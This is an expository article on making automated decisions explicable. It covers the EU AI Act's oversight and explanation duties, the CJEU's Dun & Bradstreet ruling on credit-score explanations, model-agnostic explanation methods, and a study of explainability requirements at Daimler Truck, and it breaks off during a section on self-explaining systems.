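# Making AI decisions explicable to humans: open research problems and the AI Act's demands on oversight

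## What an explicable decision is and what the AI Act requires

An automated decision is explicable when people can find out why the system made it. Banks, employers, universities and public offices now use software to make some of their decisions, and much of that software is built with machine learning. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and stores it in numbers, often millions of them, that nobody chose individually. People can see the input and the output and still not know how one led to the other. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page on the law, one reason for regulating AI is that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it becomes hard to judge whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone, for example in hiring.

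The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties concern *high-risk AI systems*, those in categories that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. It divides these duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. Several of these duties assume that someone can understand the system's output. Computer scientists have so far only partly answered the technical question of whether anyone can.

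### Explication and explanation

Suppose a logistics company uses a system to sort applications for a planner's job. The system gives 5 points for each year of experience, up to eight years, 20 points for a professional certificate and 0.3 points for each mark in an online test out of 100. It subtracts 1 point for each month out of work, up to 24 months. Applicants with 60 points or more go through to an interview. The system proposes rejecting the rest, and a recruiter confirms or overturns each proposal. One applicant has five years of experience, the certificate, 70 marks and a nine-month gap, which gives a score of 25 + 20 + 21 − 9 = 57.

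An *explication* is a technical product taken from a system that shows why the system behaved as it did. One kind is a trace of the calculation, such as the sum above. Another is a set of inputs that together decide the outcome. The applicant's experience, test mark and gap form such a set, because with those three fixed she fails with or without the certificate. A third kind is the *counterfactual*, a changed input or event that would have changed the outcome. For example, the applicant would have reached 60 with a gap of six months.

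An *explanation* is an account of the decision given to a particular person for a particular purpose. It may or may not be based on an explication. The recruiter can write "we were looking for someone with more experience" without anyone having looked at the system, but this would be misleading, because the applicant had enough experience before the gap was subtracted. The recruiter's sentence lacks what researchers call *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explication matches what the system computes. Much of the literature uses "explanation" for both explications and explanations, which makes it easy to mistake an account that satisfies its reader for one that is true of the system.

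Transparency is access to information about a system, such as the fact that it is in use, its purpose, the data that went into it and perhaps its code. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the model from input to output. The logistics company's formula is highly interpretable, but it is not transparent at all if the company keeps it secret. A neural network whose owner publishes every weight is transparent but hard to interpret.

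### What four people need from one rejection

The recruiter is the *overseer*, the person assigned to watch a high-risk system and to correct, override or stop it. She has perhaps a minute for each case, and she can still change the outcome. A reason to doubt this particular proposal helps her. In this case, the score is three points below the threshold, the nine-month gap alone explains the shortfall, and the covering letter mentions parental leave. She also needs to know where the system tends to go wrong. If it misreads dates in scanned CVs, the gap may not exist.

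The applicant wants to know whether to contest the decision and on what ground, or what to do differently next time. The formula itself would hardly help her. The test in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, is whether people can effectively challenge the decision. "The system took nine points off for a gap in your employment, and without that you would have gone through" meets that test, while "Your profile did not match our requirements" does not.

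An auditor learns little from a single rejection because she needs to know how the system treats all applicants, including future ones. She asks whether the deduction for gaps falls mainly on women, and whether it can ever outweigh everything else. She cannot simply trust the company's answers, so she needs evidence she can check herself, such as logs or permission to run the system on her own inputs. Some auditors can legally demand such evidence. The AI Office, the Commission body that directly supervises certain systems, may order their operators to give it access to those systems and explanations of them, under powers added in July 2026 and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

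The developer, who has to repair the system, needs to know where the nine points come from. Fixing a faulty date reader is different from fixing a deduction that the system learned from twenty years of old hiring decisions. The developer can use long technical explications that would not help anyone else.

These needs conflict. An explanation short enough for the recruiter leaves out what the developer is looking for, and if applicants get the full formula, the next round of applicants will learn from it to hide their gaps.

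### Formal verification

The auditor may not be able to try every case her questions cover. Counting in whole years, marks and months, the logistics company's system has 9 × 2 × 101 × 25 = 45,450 possible inputs, which a program can try in a moment. But a system with fifty yes-or-no inputs has about a million billion combinations, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 35 years. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification for every input in a stated range, without trying each one.

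The work begins with a description of the system precise enough to calculate with, here the formula and the threshold. Somebody then writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The auditor might write that no one who would go through without a gap may fail because of one. With s for the score, e for experience, c for the certificate, t for the test mark and g for the gap, this becomes:

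if s(e, c, t, 0) ≥ 60, then s(e, c, t, g) ≥ 60, for all e, c, t and g in range.

A *verifier* is a program that takes the description and the specification, attempts the proof and returns "holds", "fails" or "undecided". Here it returns "fails", together with a *counterexample*, an input on which the system violates the specification. The rejected applicant is one example, scoring 66 points without the gap and 57 with it. Anyone who doubts the result can check it by running the system on those two inputs.

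Another specification is that a better test mark never lowers the score if everything else stays the same. Subtracting the score at mark t from the score at a higher mark t′ cancels the terms for experience, certificate and gap, and leaves 0.3 × (t′ − t), which is never negative. The verifier returns "holds", and the subtraction can serve as a *certificate*, a record of the proof that a second, simpler program can check. Certificates matter because verifiers are large programs with bugs, and an auditor who has a certificate needs to trust only the small checker.

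A verifier usually returns "undecided" because it approximates. A cruder verifier might work out the range of each score separately, find that any score lies between −24 and 90, and conclude that the difference between two scores lies between −114 and 114. The specification about test marks is true, but this range cannot confirm it because it includes negative numbers. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that both scores belong to the same applicant. Verifiers for neural networks often use such bounds because exact reasoning takes too much computation, and they return "undecided" when the bounds are too wide.

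A verifier is *sound* if it never returns a wrong "holds", and *complete* if it always reaches an answer. The crude verifier is sound but incomplete. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete. Soundness matters more for oversight because running the counterexample exposes a wrong "fails", while a wrong "holds" looks the same as a right one. Completeness mostly requires more computing time, and the time that exact methods need for neural networks can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

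Even a sound "holds" result covers only what went into the proof. If the description leaves out the program that reads dates from CVs, the proof does not cover misread dates. A system can also meet the specification about test marks and still penalise parental leave. Somebody has to write down the property that matters, and fairness in hiring is not easy to express as a formula.

### Systems designed to be understood

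Verifiers often have to deal with systems that nobody designed to be proved correct or understood. A German research programme instead aims to build *perspicuous* systems, which engineers design from the start so that people can understand them. *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*, an interview from about 2024 (Hermanns and Steffen), says the programme has 50 to 60 researchers and receives roughly 3 million euros a year from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funder. Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University who comes from verification, does not think that only AI systems are hard to understand. His prime example is the software behind the diesel emissions scandal, which contained no AI and which courts were still partly trying to decipher some seven years after the scandal came to light.

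He also explains why lawmakers want human oversight. High-risk systems must not discriminate, but he considers this close to impossible with current AI technology. In his account, the law therefore makes a qualified person responsible for overseeing the system, so that the usual insurance and compensation arrangements can work. If he is right, the overseer answers for whatever the system gets wrong, which is a lot to ask of someone who cannot tell when it is failing. He therefore asks engineers which properties they can guarantee, and how.

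One modest example Hermanns gives is a battery charger with open software. An owner might reprogram it to stop at 70 per cent to make the battery last longer, but a clumsy change could overheat the battery and start a fire. Hermanns would like the owner to be able to submit the changed code to a verifier and get back a proof that it stays within the safety limits. He adds that even in this case, interesting technical questions remain wide open.

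### What the Act requires, article by article

Hiring is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the European Commission names CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, under Article 6(3) as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Scoring applicants on their work history looks like profiling on any ordinary reading.

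Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system becomes a risk or changes substantially, and they must support monitoring by the provider and deployer once the system is in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it leaves open whether the logistics company's log keeps the four input values, the version of the formula and the threshold, without which nobody can recompute the 57 points a year later.

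Article 13 requires the provider to design the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that can lead to risks and, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such capabilities may well read "where applicable" as permission to leave that entry blank, but the general duty to make the output interpretable still applies.

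Article 14 deals with the overseer. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider to deliver the system in such a way that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A *runtime monitor* could help here, a program that watches a system in use and raises an alarm when a stated condition is broken, say when the share of applicants who fail because of a gap passes a set limit.
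- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Explications may not cure it. Hermanns mentions psychological studies which suggest that people trust a system more the more mysterious it is to them, and less once they understand it. He would rather aim at trustworthiness, meaning good grounds for trust.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. This is where faithfulness counts most, since a recruiter who reads an unfaithful chart correctly still gets the system wrong.
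- (d) Decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system by a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In hiring this is trivial, because the applications simply wait. For a lorry on a motorway, reaching a safe state is itself something that engineers have to specify and verify.

Under Article 26, the company, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. The competence requirement is stricter than the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee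 that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Very often, the deployer did not build the system. If the provider supplied no usable explication under Article 13, the logistics company can pass on little except the recruiter's impression.

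None of these five articles names a technical method. Article 14(4)(c) comes closest by mentioning interpretation tools, but none of the five addresses whether such tools are faithful. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand by the provider, which describes statistical testing rather than proof. A provider may use formal verification as evidence but is not obliged to. Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the requirements can become stricter as methods improve. Standards bodies are drafting the technical detail.

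It is debatable whether the vagueness is a fault. A provider could meet the letter of Article 13 with a polished bar chart that nobody ever checked against the model. Hermanns is not troubled by vague wording because it makes it harder for large technology companies to evade the rules. That may be true for a regulator with good engineers, but it is less reassuring for a recruiter who has the chart in front of her and a minute to decide.

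### When the duties apply, and to which systems

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. For Annex III systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, the postponed sections apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the sections were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were both late. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) adds that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in May 2026.

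Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Recital 39 applies this exemption to the type and model, so once one unit has lawfully reached the market, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor who launches a CV-ranking product in November 2027 could still be selling it to new employers in 2030. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

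The word "design" is hard to apply to machine learning. The recital refers in one place to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to a "significant change". A routine retraining on last year's applications could fall between the two, because it keeps the form of the model's formula but changes every number in it.

Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on motor vehicles. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 do not apply to these products. Sectoral laws are to impose requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 instead. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the Act's requirements on logs, transparency and oversight, should apply by 2 August 2028. The recital's list of requirements to carry over does not include Article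 26, the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may also limit Articles 9 to 15 where sectoral law already protects people equally well.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social ministry, gave this date before the AI Act was amended. The date still holds because Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the amending regulation does not change it. Obligations that the amendments do not specifically address keep their dates, according to a legal summary on Mondaq (2026).

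It is much less clear which systems the right in Article 86 covers. The right depends on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, is among the rules postponed to December 2027. Annex III already lists hiring, which could be enough for the right to apply, but Article 111 seems to rule this out for older systems. It exempts their operators from the whole Regulation, and deployers are operators. Read literally, it removes Article 86 for every hiring system in use today until someone significantly changes the system's design after that date. Recital 40, which justifies the postponement, does not mention this problem.

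An applicant turned down this year probably has a stronger claim under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which the Court of Justice has already ruled on credit scoring. Article 86 applies only where other Union law does not already grant the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc expected Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because the GDPR already has an equivalent and because it covers only high-risk systems.

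## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit ratings. The woman, called CK in court papers, spent more than five years trying to find out why she had failed. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what people can demand to know about an automated decision.

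CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide it. D&B argued that the information was a trade secret, but lost before the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic data received "equal weighting" in her score, and it told her nothing further after losing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, nevertheless found that D&B had given her enough information.

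CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information D&B had sent her showed a very good credit standing, even though the operator had acted on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that a company can give a false explanation if nobody can check it. Its expert listed the minimum CK would need: the personal data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, D&B should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

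### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complicated. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually" done, it has to be faithful. The Court applied this requirement to CK's case, holding that D&B must explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had sent her.

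A bare formula does not meet this standard. The Court ruled out both "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that people have a right under Article 22 of the GDPR to express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and that they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for it. The formula is a good explication, but CK needed an explanation based on it. The word "complex" seems to leave room for a formula short enough for anyone to work through.

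The Court instead proposed a counterfactual explanation. It wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This suggestion concerns one kind of case and leaves other forms of explanation open.

The Court responded less fully to the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. CK can demand to see her personal data and check that they are correct. But the Court combined the question of whether she must also be able to check the explanation with two others, and its joint answer contains no such requirement. She therefore cannot test for herself whether she has received the faithful explanation she has a right to.

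### Two true counterfactuals

Suppose a company scores applicants by this formula and accepts anyone with 60 points or more:

score = 40 + 2 × (years at current address) + 5 × (monthly income in thousands of euros)

An applicant who has lived at her address for two years and earns €2,000 a month scores 40 + 4 + 10 = 54 points, and the company refuses her. She would have scored 60 with five years at the address (40 + 10 + 10) or with an income of €3,200 (40 + 4 + 16). Both counterfactuals are true, and neither change is larger than it needs to be, since four full years would have given her only 58 points and any income below €3,200 would have left her short of 60.

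They suggest different reasons, though. According to the first, she moved too recently, and according to the second, she earns too little. Only the first would lead her to object if the company has the wrong date for her move, and only the second if it has missed her second job. A lawyer who heard the first might ask whether the points for address work against recent immigrants, but one who heard only about income would not think to ask. A company that doesn't want to discuss its address rule can therefore tell every applicant about income without saying anything false.

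Some combinations of more years at the address and a higher income also give 60 points, such as four years and €2,400 or three years and €2,800. The company could report the smallest change, but it would have to choose an exchange rate between years and euros and a way to measure distance, and nothing in the applicant's file determines either choice. If the company adds up the changes, five years at the address is the nearest way to pass when a year counts as less than €400, and the higher income is nearest when a year counts as more. If it measures straight-line distance instead, one of the combinations can be nearest.

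The advice can also fail when she follows it, because the counterfactual changes her income and keeps everything else the same. If she moves to another city for a job at €3,200, her years at the address drop to zero and she scores 56.

The CJEU did not decide which counterfactual a company has to give. One could read its wording, about a variation in "the personal data taken into account", as asking for one counterfactual per input. That would be fair and easy here, but it gets harder with more inputs. If an applicant with twelve weak points could pass by improving any six of them, there are 924 ways to choose the six. The company writes the letter, so it would choose which of these to include.

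### Methods that query the model without opening it

With a formula this short, the company can find the counterfactuals by algebra. For a large learned model, it will probably use a *model-agnostic* method, a program that sends inputs to the model and records the outputs without examining the model's internals. Such a program could find that the applicant passes at five years and fails at four without access to the rule that a year is worth two points. The method works on any model, including one whose internals the supplier keeps secret, but it reveals only how the model responds to the inputs tried. A single run can prove that a counterfactual works, but proving that no smaller change would have worked means ruling out every smaller change, which requires a verifier if the model's score can rise and fall unpredictably.

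Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten such methods with what they take the Act to require. They picked methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys cited and gave each one marks from 1 to 5 on seven properties, in three groups:

- Faithfulness covers whether a method names only inputs that influence the result, whether it leaves out only inputs that do not, and whether it covers the model's full rationale.
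- Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explications, and whether someone can manipulate the explication.
- Complexity covers how few inputs the explication mentions and how detailed it is.

They then work out from the Act which properties each provision requires. In their reading, Article 86 requires the first two faithfulness properties, stability across similar cases, and a small number of inputs. They treat resistance to manipulation as half required and do not include full coverage of the model's rationale.

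The counterfactual method DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals at once, shows how the marks turn into a score. It has 5 and 3 for the two faithfulness properties, an average of 4 out of 5, or 0.8. For stability it has 1 out of 5, and for resistance to manipulation 4 out of 5 at half weight, so its robustness is (0.2 + 0.4) / 1.5 = 0.4. It has 4 out of 5 for naming few inputs, again 0.8. The average of the three groups is 0.67. The same calculation gives these results for five of the ten methods under Article 86:

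| Method | What it returns | Faithfulness | Robustness | Few inputs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a share of the score for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | a short if-then rule that nearly always fixes the result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | if-then rules built with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
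| LIME | a simple weighted sum fitted around the case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The low stability mark for DiCE matters most for the CJEU's suggestion. Sovrano and colleagues report that DiCE's counterfactuals change from one run to the next because the search starts at random points, so the refused applicant could ask twice and get two different reasons. They add that counterfactual methods in general depend heavily on the chosen distance measure. The criteria also conflict here, because a letter kept short by mentioning only her address leaves out income, which influenced the result just as much.

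The scores call for some caution. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, which the three researchers then revised against the literature. They state that the marks only rank these ten methods against each other and do not prove that anyone complies with the law. A method that lacks a property entirely gets a mark of 1, which still earns it 0.2. The rankings held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the marks, which involved most of the judgement. I would rely least on SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness, because the Shapley values it uses can give weight to an input that has no bearing on the decision, as the tumour classifier discussed later shows. Nobody has yet tried the scoring on a system in real use.

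### Who gets to see a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to information when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

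*High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) discusses a more general version of this arrangement, called *qualified transparency*. Expert bodies get full access to a system but must keep what they learn confidential. One argument for this is that it protects the company, since competitors could copy a published formula and applicants could game it. Experts can also test a system in ways that an individual cannot, and look for harm spread so thinly over many people that no one person would notice it. Another argument applied in CK's case, because the list of scores that would have let her check D&B's answer might have exposed other people's data.

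The argument against leaving it to authorities is that CK is the one who has to contest the decision. An official can confirm that D&B applied its formula correctly without knowing that the address it used is wrong. Authorities may also lack the capacity. Söderlund, who thinks the AI Act largely establishes qualified transparency, expects its national overseers to struggle with the breadth of their task and with systems that remain opaque even to people with full access. She also points out that the Act relies mostly on providers to assess their own high-risk systems.

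Counterfactuals do not avoid the conflict with secrecy, because they reveal information about the formula. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the company uses a weighted sum of years and income. Her two counterfactuals are two points on the line between refusal and acceptance, which are enough to determine it. She can then work out that a year counts as much as €400 of monthly income, and predict the decision for every other applicant. With 250 inputs she would need about 250 such points, so a single letter would reveal very little. The argument for secrecy is therefore weakest for the complicated formulas that companies most want to protect, at least when one person asks for one explanation.

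### Later rulings, and a score people can recalculate

Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. The explanation has to address the individual's case, and companies that withhold it risk a fine. In Germany, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, went further and required a credit bureau to explain which inputs affected the score, how, and with what weight. The court rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

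Other German courts were less receptive. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that most civil courts had merely found new arguments for their old position. Three weeks later, on 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on four lawsuits against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the court in Dresden, which had not established whether a score was decisive in any refusal. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, the judges made this easier to prove by telling courts to presume that a score was decisive if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA passes it on.

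The claimants did better on the content of the explanation. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain in such cases how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and that it cannot avoid this by referring generally to trade secrets. Weights have a problem similar to the one with counterfactuals, because which weight is larger depends on the units. In the illustrative score, income's weight of 5 points per thousand euros is larger than the 2 points per year, but the same weight expressed as half a point per hundred euros is smaller.

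A new German law also obliges SCHUFA, from 20 November 2026, to explain its calculations transparently whether or not a person has been refused, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). SCHUFA had already replaced its main score in March. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* describes the new score as a points system that consumers can recalculate themselves, with twelve criteria instead of about 250. This formula may be simple enough to serve as the explanation, but it covers only the score. A consumer who does not know her bank's threshold cannot work out what would have got her the loan, and SCHUFA may not know the threshold either. The older scores remain in use, and SCHUFA plans to abolish them by the end of 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*.

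### How Article 86 differs

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also apply where a person makes the final decision, like the recruiter who confirms each rejection. Under the GDPR, the job applicant would first have to argue that the recruiter's minute of attention was a formality, and she might succeed. In August 2026, a European data protection authority fined a platform for deactivating accounts without human assessment. The case is open to appeal, but National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* concludes from it that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention.

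The content differs too. The CJEU requires the company to explain how it used a person's data to reach the result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which would include whatever the recruiter added. The phrase "main elements" seems to allow a selective explanation, and Sovrano and colleagues read it that way when they leave full coverage off their list. It is harder for a selective explanation to meet the CJEU's requirement that people can understand which of their data the company used.

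It is also less clear whom CK would have to ask under Article 86. Her GDPR claim was against D&B, which calculated the score. Article 86 puts the duty on a deployer who takes a decision, but in her case D&B ran the system and the phone operator refused the contract. If the operator does not count as a deployer, neither company fully fits the wording.

Two cases about Article 86 have reached the CJEU. The first is again a dispute between a phone company and a customer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). The questions include whether a court can order the company to produce its source code and algorithm (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In the second, a national court asks whether an expert's check of the algorithm's result, based on professional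 experience, satisfies the right to an explanation (summarised by EU Law Radar). Both were still pending in May 2026, when Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither could succeed under Article 86, which did not yet apply.

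## A truck maker that has to write explainability into its requirements

D&B had to explain a score only after a phone operator had relied on it to refuse a customer. A manufacturer can start earlier by writing explainability into its *requirements*, which state what a product must do and give engineers something to build and test against. Explainability is a *non-functional* requirement, like security or ease of use. It describes a quality of the whole system, so no single function can fulfil it.

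In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at Daimler Truck try to write explainability requirements. RE stands for requirements engineering, the work of collecting, writing and checking requirements. The practitioners worked on Active Side Guard Assist, which monitors the side of a truck for cyclists and pedestrians. EU and UN vehicle rules require such a system, but the AI Act's transparency and oversight requirements apply to trucks only through sectoral law.

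### Eight practitioners and nine techniques

Six of the eight participants were engineers and two were AI researchers. The study's researchers recorded them thinking aloud as they worked through three sessions. In the first session, three groups collected explainability needs through interviews, brainstorming or an analysis of the driver's tasks. The researchers and participants then merged the results into one document. In the second, new groups wrote requirements as structured sentences, as diagrams of who does what with the system, or as *softgoal graphs*, which show how goals help or harm each other. In the third, they checked the requirements through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with the law.

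The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. When they brainstormed, they turned to performance and safety, which they knew how to measure. The requirements they wrote overlapped with those for transparency, fairness and accountability, and mixed general aims with details. The participants were unsure how anyone would test these requirements, and the diagrams had no *acceptance criteria*, the conditions a product must meet to pass. In the third session they often discussed the wording of a requirement instead of whether an explanation would help its user. Those who compared the requirements with the law had no lawyer in the room and struggled with the legal terms.

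Habiba and colleagues conclude that confusion at the start carries through to the end. They propose a framework that would keep the existing techniques while making trade-offs explicit and requirements easier to trace from one phase to the next. The framework is still only a plan, but once it exists, they want the same practitioners whose difficulties shaped it to assess whether it suits them.

The study is good evidence that these difficulties occur even among people who know the product, but it covered only one company, so it doesn't show how common they are. Only two or three people used each technique, so an apparent weakness of softgoal graphs may be due to the two participants who used them. No group wrote requirements for another quality, such as ease of use, for comparison, so some of the difficulties may arise with any non-functional requirement.

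### Rewriting "the system shall be explainable"

Part of the difficulty is that the same system can be explainable to one person and not to another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), gives the example of a navigation system that leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on. The log of traffic messages fully explains the detour to an engineer, but most drivers could not understand it.

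Definitions of explainability in requirements engineering contain several variables that have to be specified. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares a 2019 definition by Köhl and colleagues with later ones. Under the 2019 definition, a system is explainable if some means M can produce an explanation E of a phenomenon X, with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C. E counts as an explanation only if it makes any representative member of G understand X with respect to Y. *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) reviewed 229 papers and arrived at a similar definition, with an addressee A instead of the group and an "explainer" instead of the means. The explainer can be a person, such as a doctor who interprets a diagnosis system's findings for a patient.

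Under both definitions, explainability depends on whether the recipient understands. The word "representative" means that a system does not fail just because one driver cannot read a map, but it also lets a manufacturer dismiss anyone who did not understand as unrepresentative. A requirement should therefore specify in advance who takes part in the test.

According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026), an explainability requirement must state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form and in how much detail, and how someone will check it. Developers build inconsistent solutions that are hard to validate when the requirement leaves too much open, but an overly specific requirement may be impossible to implement.

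Suppose a truck has a side assistant that warns the driver when it detects a person. It also warns when dirt covers its sensor, because it then cannot rule a person out. (The details and figures in this example are illustrative.) The first draft reads:

"The system shall be explainable."

This does not name an addressee. A mechanic would want sensor readings and an accident investigator would want a recording, but neither would help the driver. The mechanic and the investigator get requirements of their own, and this one becomes:

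"The system shall explain its warnings to the driver."

The next thing to settle is the occasion. A driver in the middle of a turn should be looking at the road and the mirrors, so she has no time for a sentence:

"When the system warns the driver during a turn, it shall show the reason as a symbol within 0.3 seconds."

"The reason" could still mean anything from a dirty lens to the settings of the detection software. The content should depend on what the driver can do about it, and here she can either look for a person or clean the sensor. With this and a test added, the requirement reads:

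"When the system warns the driver during a turn, it shall show a symbol for each cause (person detected, sensor covered) within 0.3 seconds. The symbols shall match the causes in the system's log in each of 200 staged warnings. After a test drive, at least 18 of 20 professional drivers new to the display shall correctly say why the system warned them and what to do about it."

Engineers can build a system to meet this requirement, and the system can fail the test. In the test, drivers report what they understood, because asking them whether they would like an explanation is unreliable. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes because they don't think of the drawbacks.

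Passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. If only 72 per cent of all such drivers understood the display, a sample of 20 would still pass about one time in twenty. A display that is wrong in 1.5 per cent of warnings would pass the 200 trials about as often. Formal verification could improve on the second test, because the program that chooses the symbols is small and its specification is short: in every state the program can reach, it shows a symbol exactly when the log records the corresponding cause. If a sound verifier confirmed this, the result would cover every warning the program could give. Verification cannot replace the first test, because it cannot check whether drivers understand the display.

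Obaidi and colleagues built a tool in which a language model drafts explainability requirements and checks them against ten quality properties. Six requirements engineers needed 23.5 per cent less time with it, and 18 developers rated the results about as highly as requirements written by hand. Nobody tested whether the resulting explanations helped the people who received them.

### A loop that builds explanations

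The truck can show a cause only if its software tracks causes. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), an architecture for systems that explain their own behaviour while they run. In the paper's example, a car approaches roadworks on the opposite lane. A controller decides who may enter the narrow stretch and tells the car to stop, although its driver sees a clear road.

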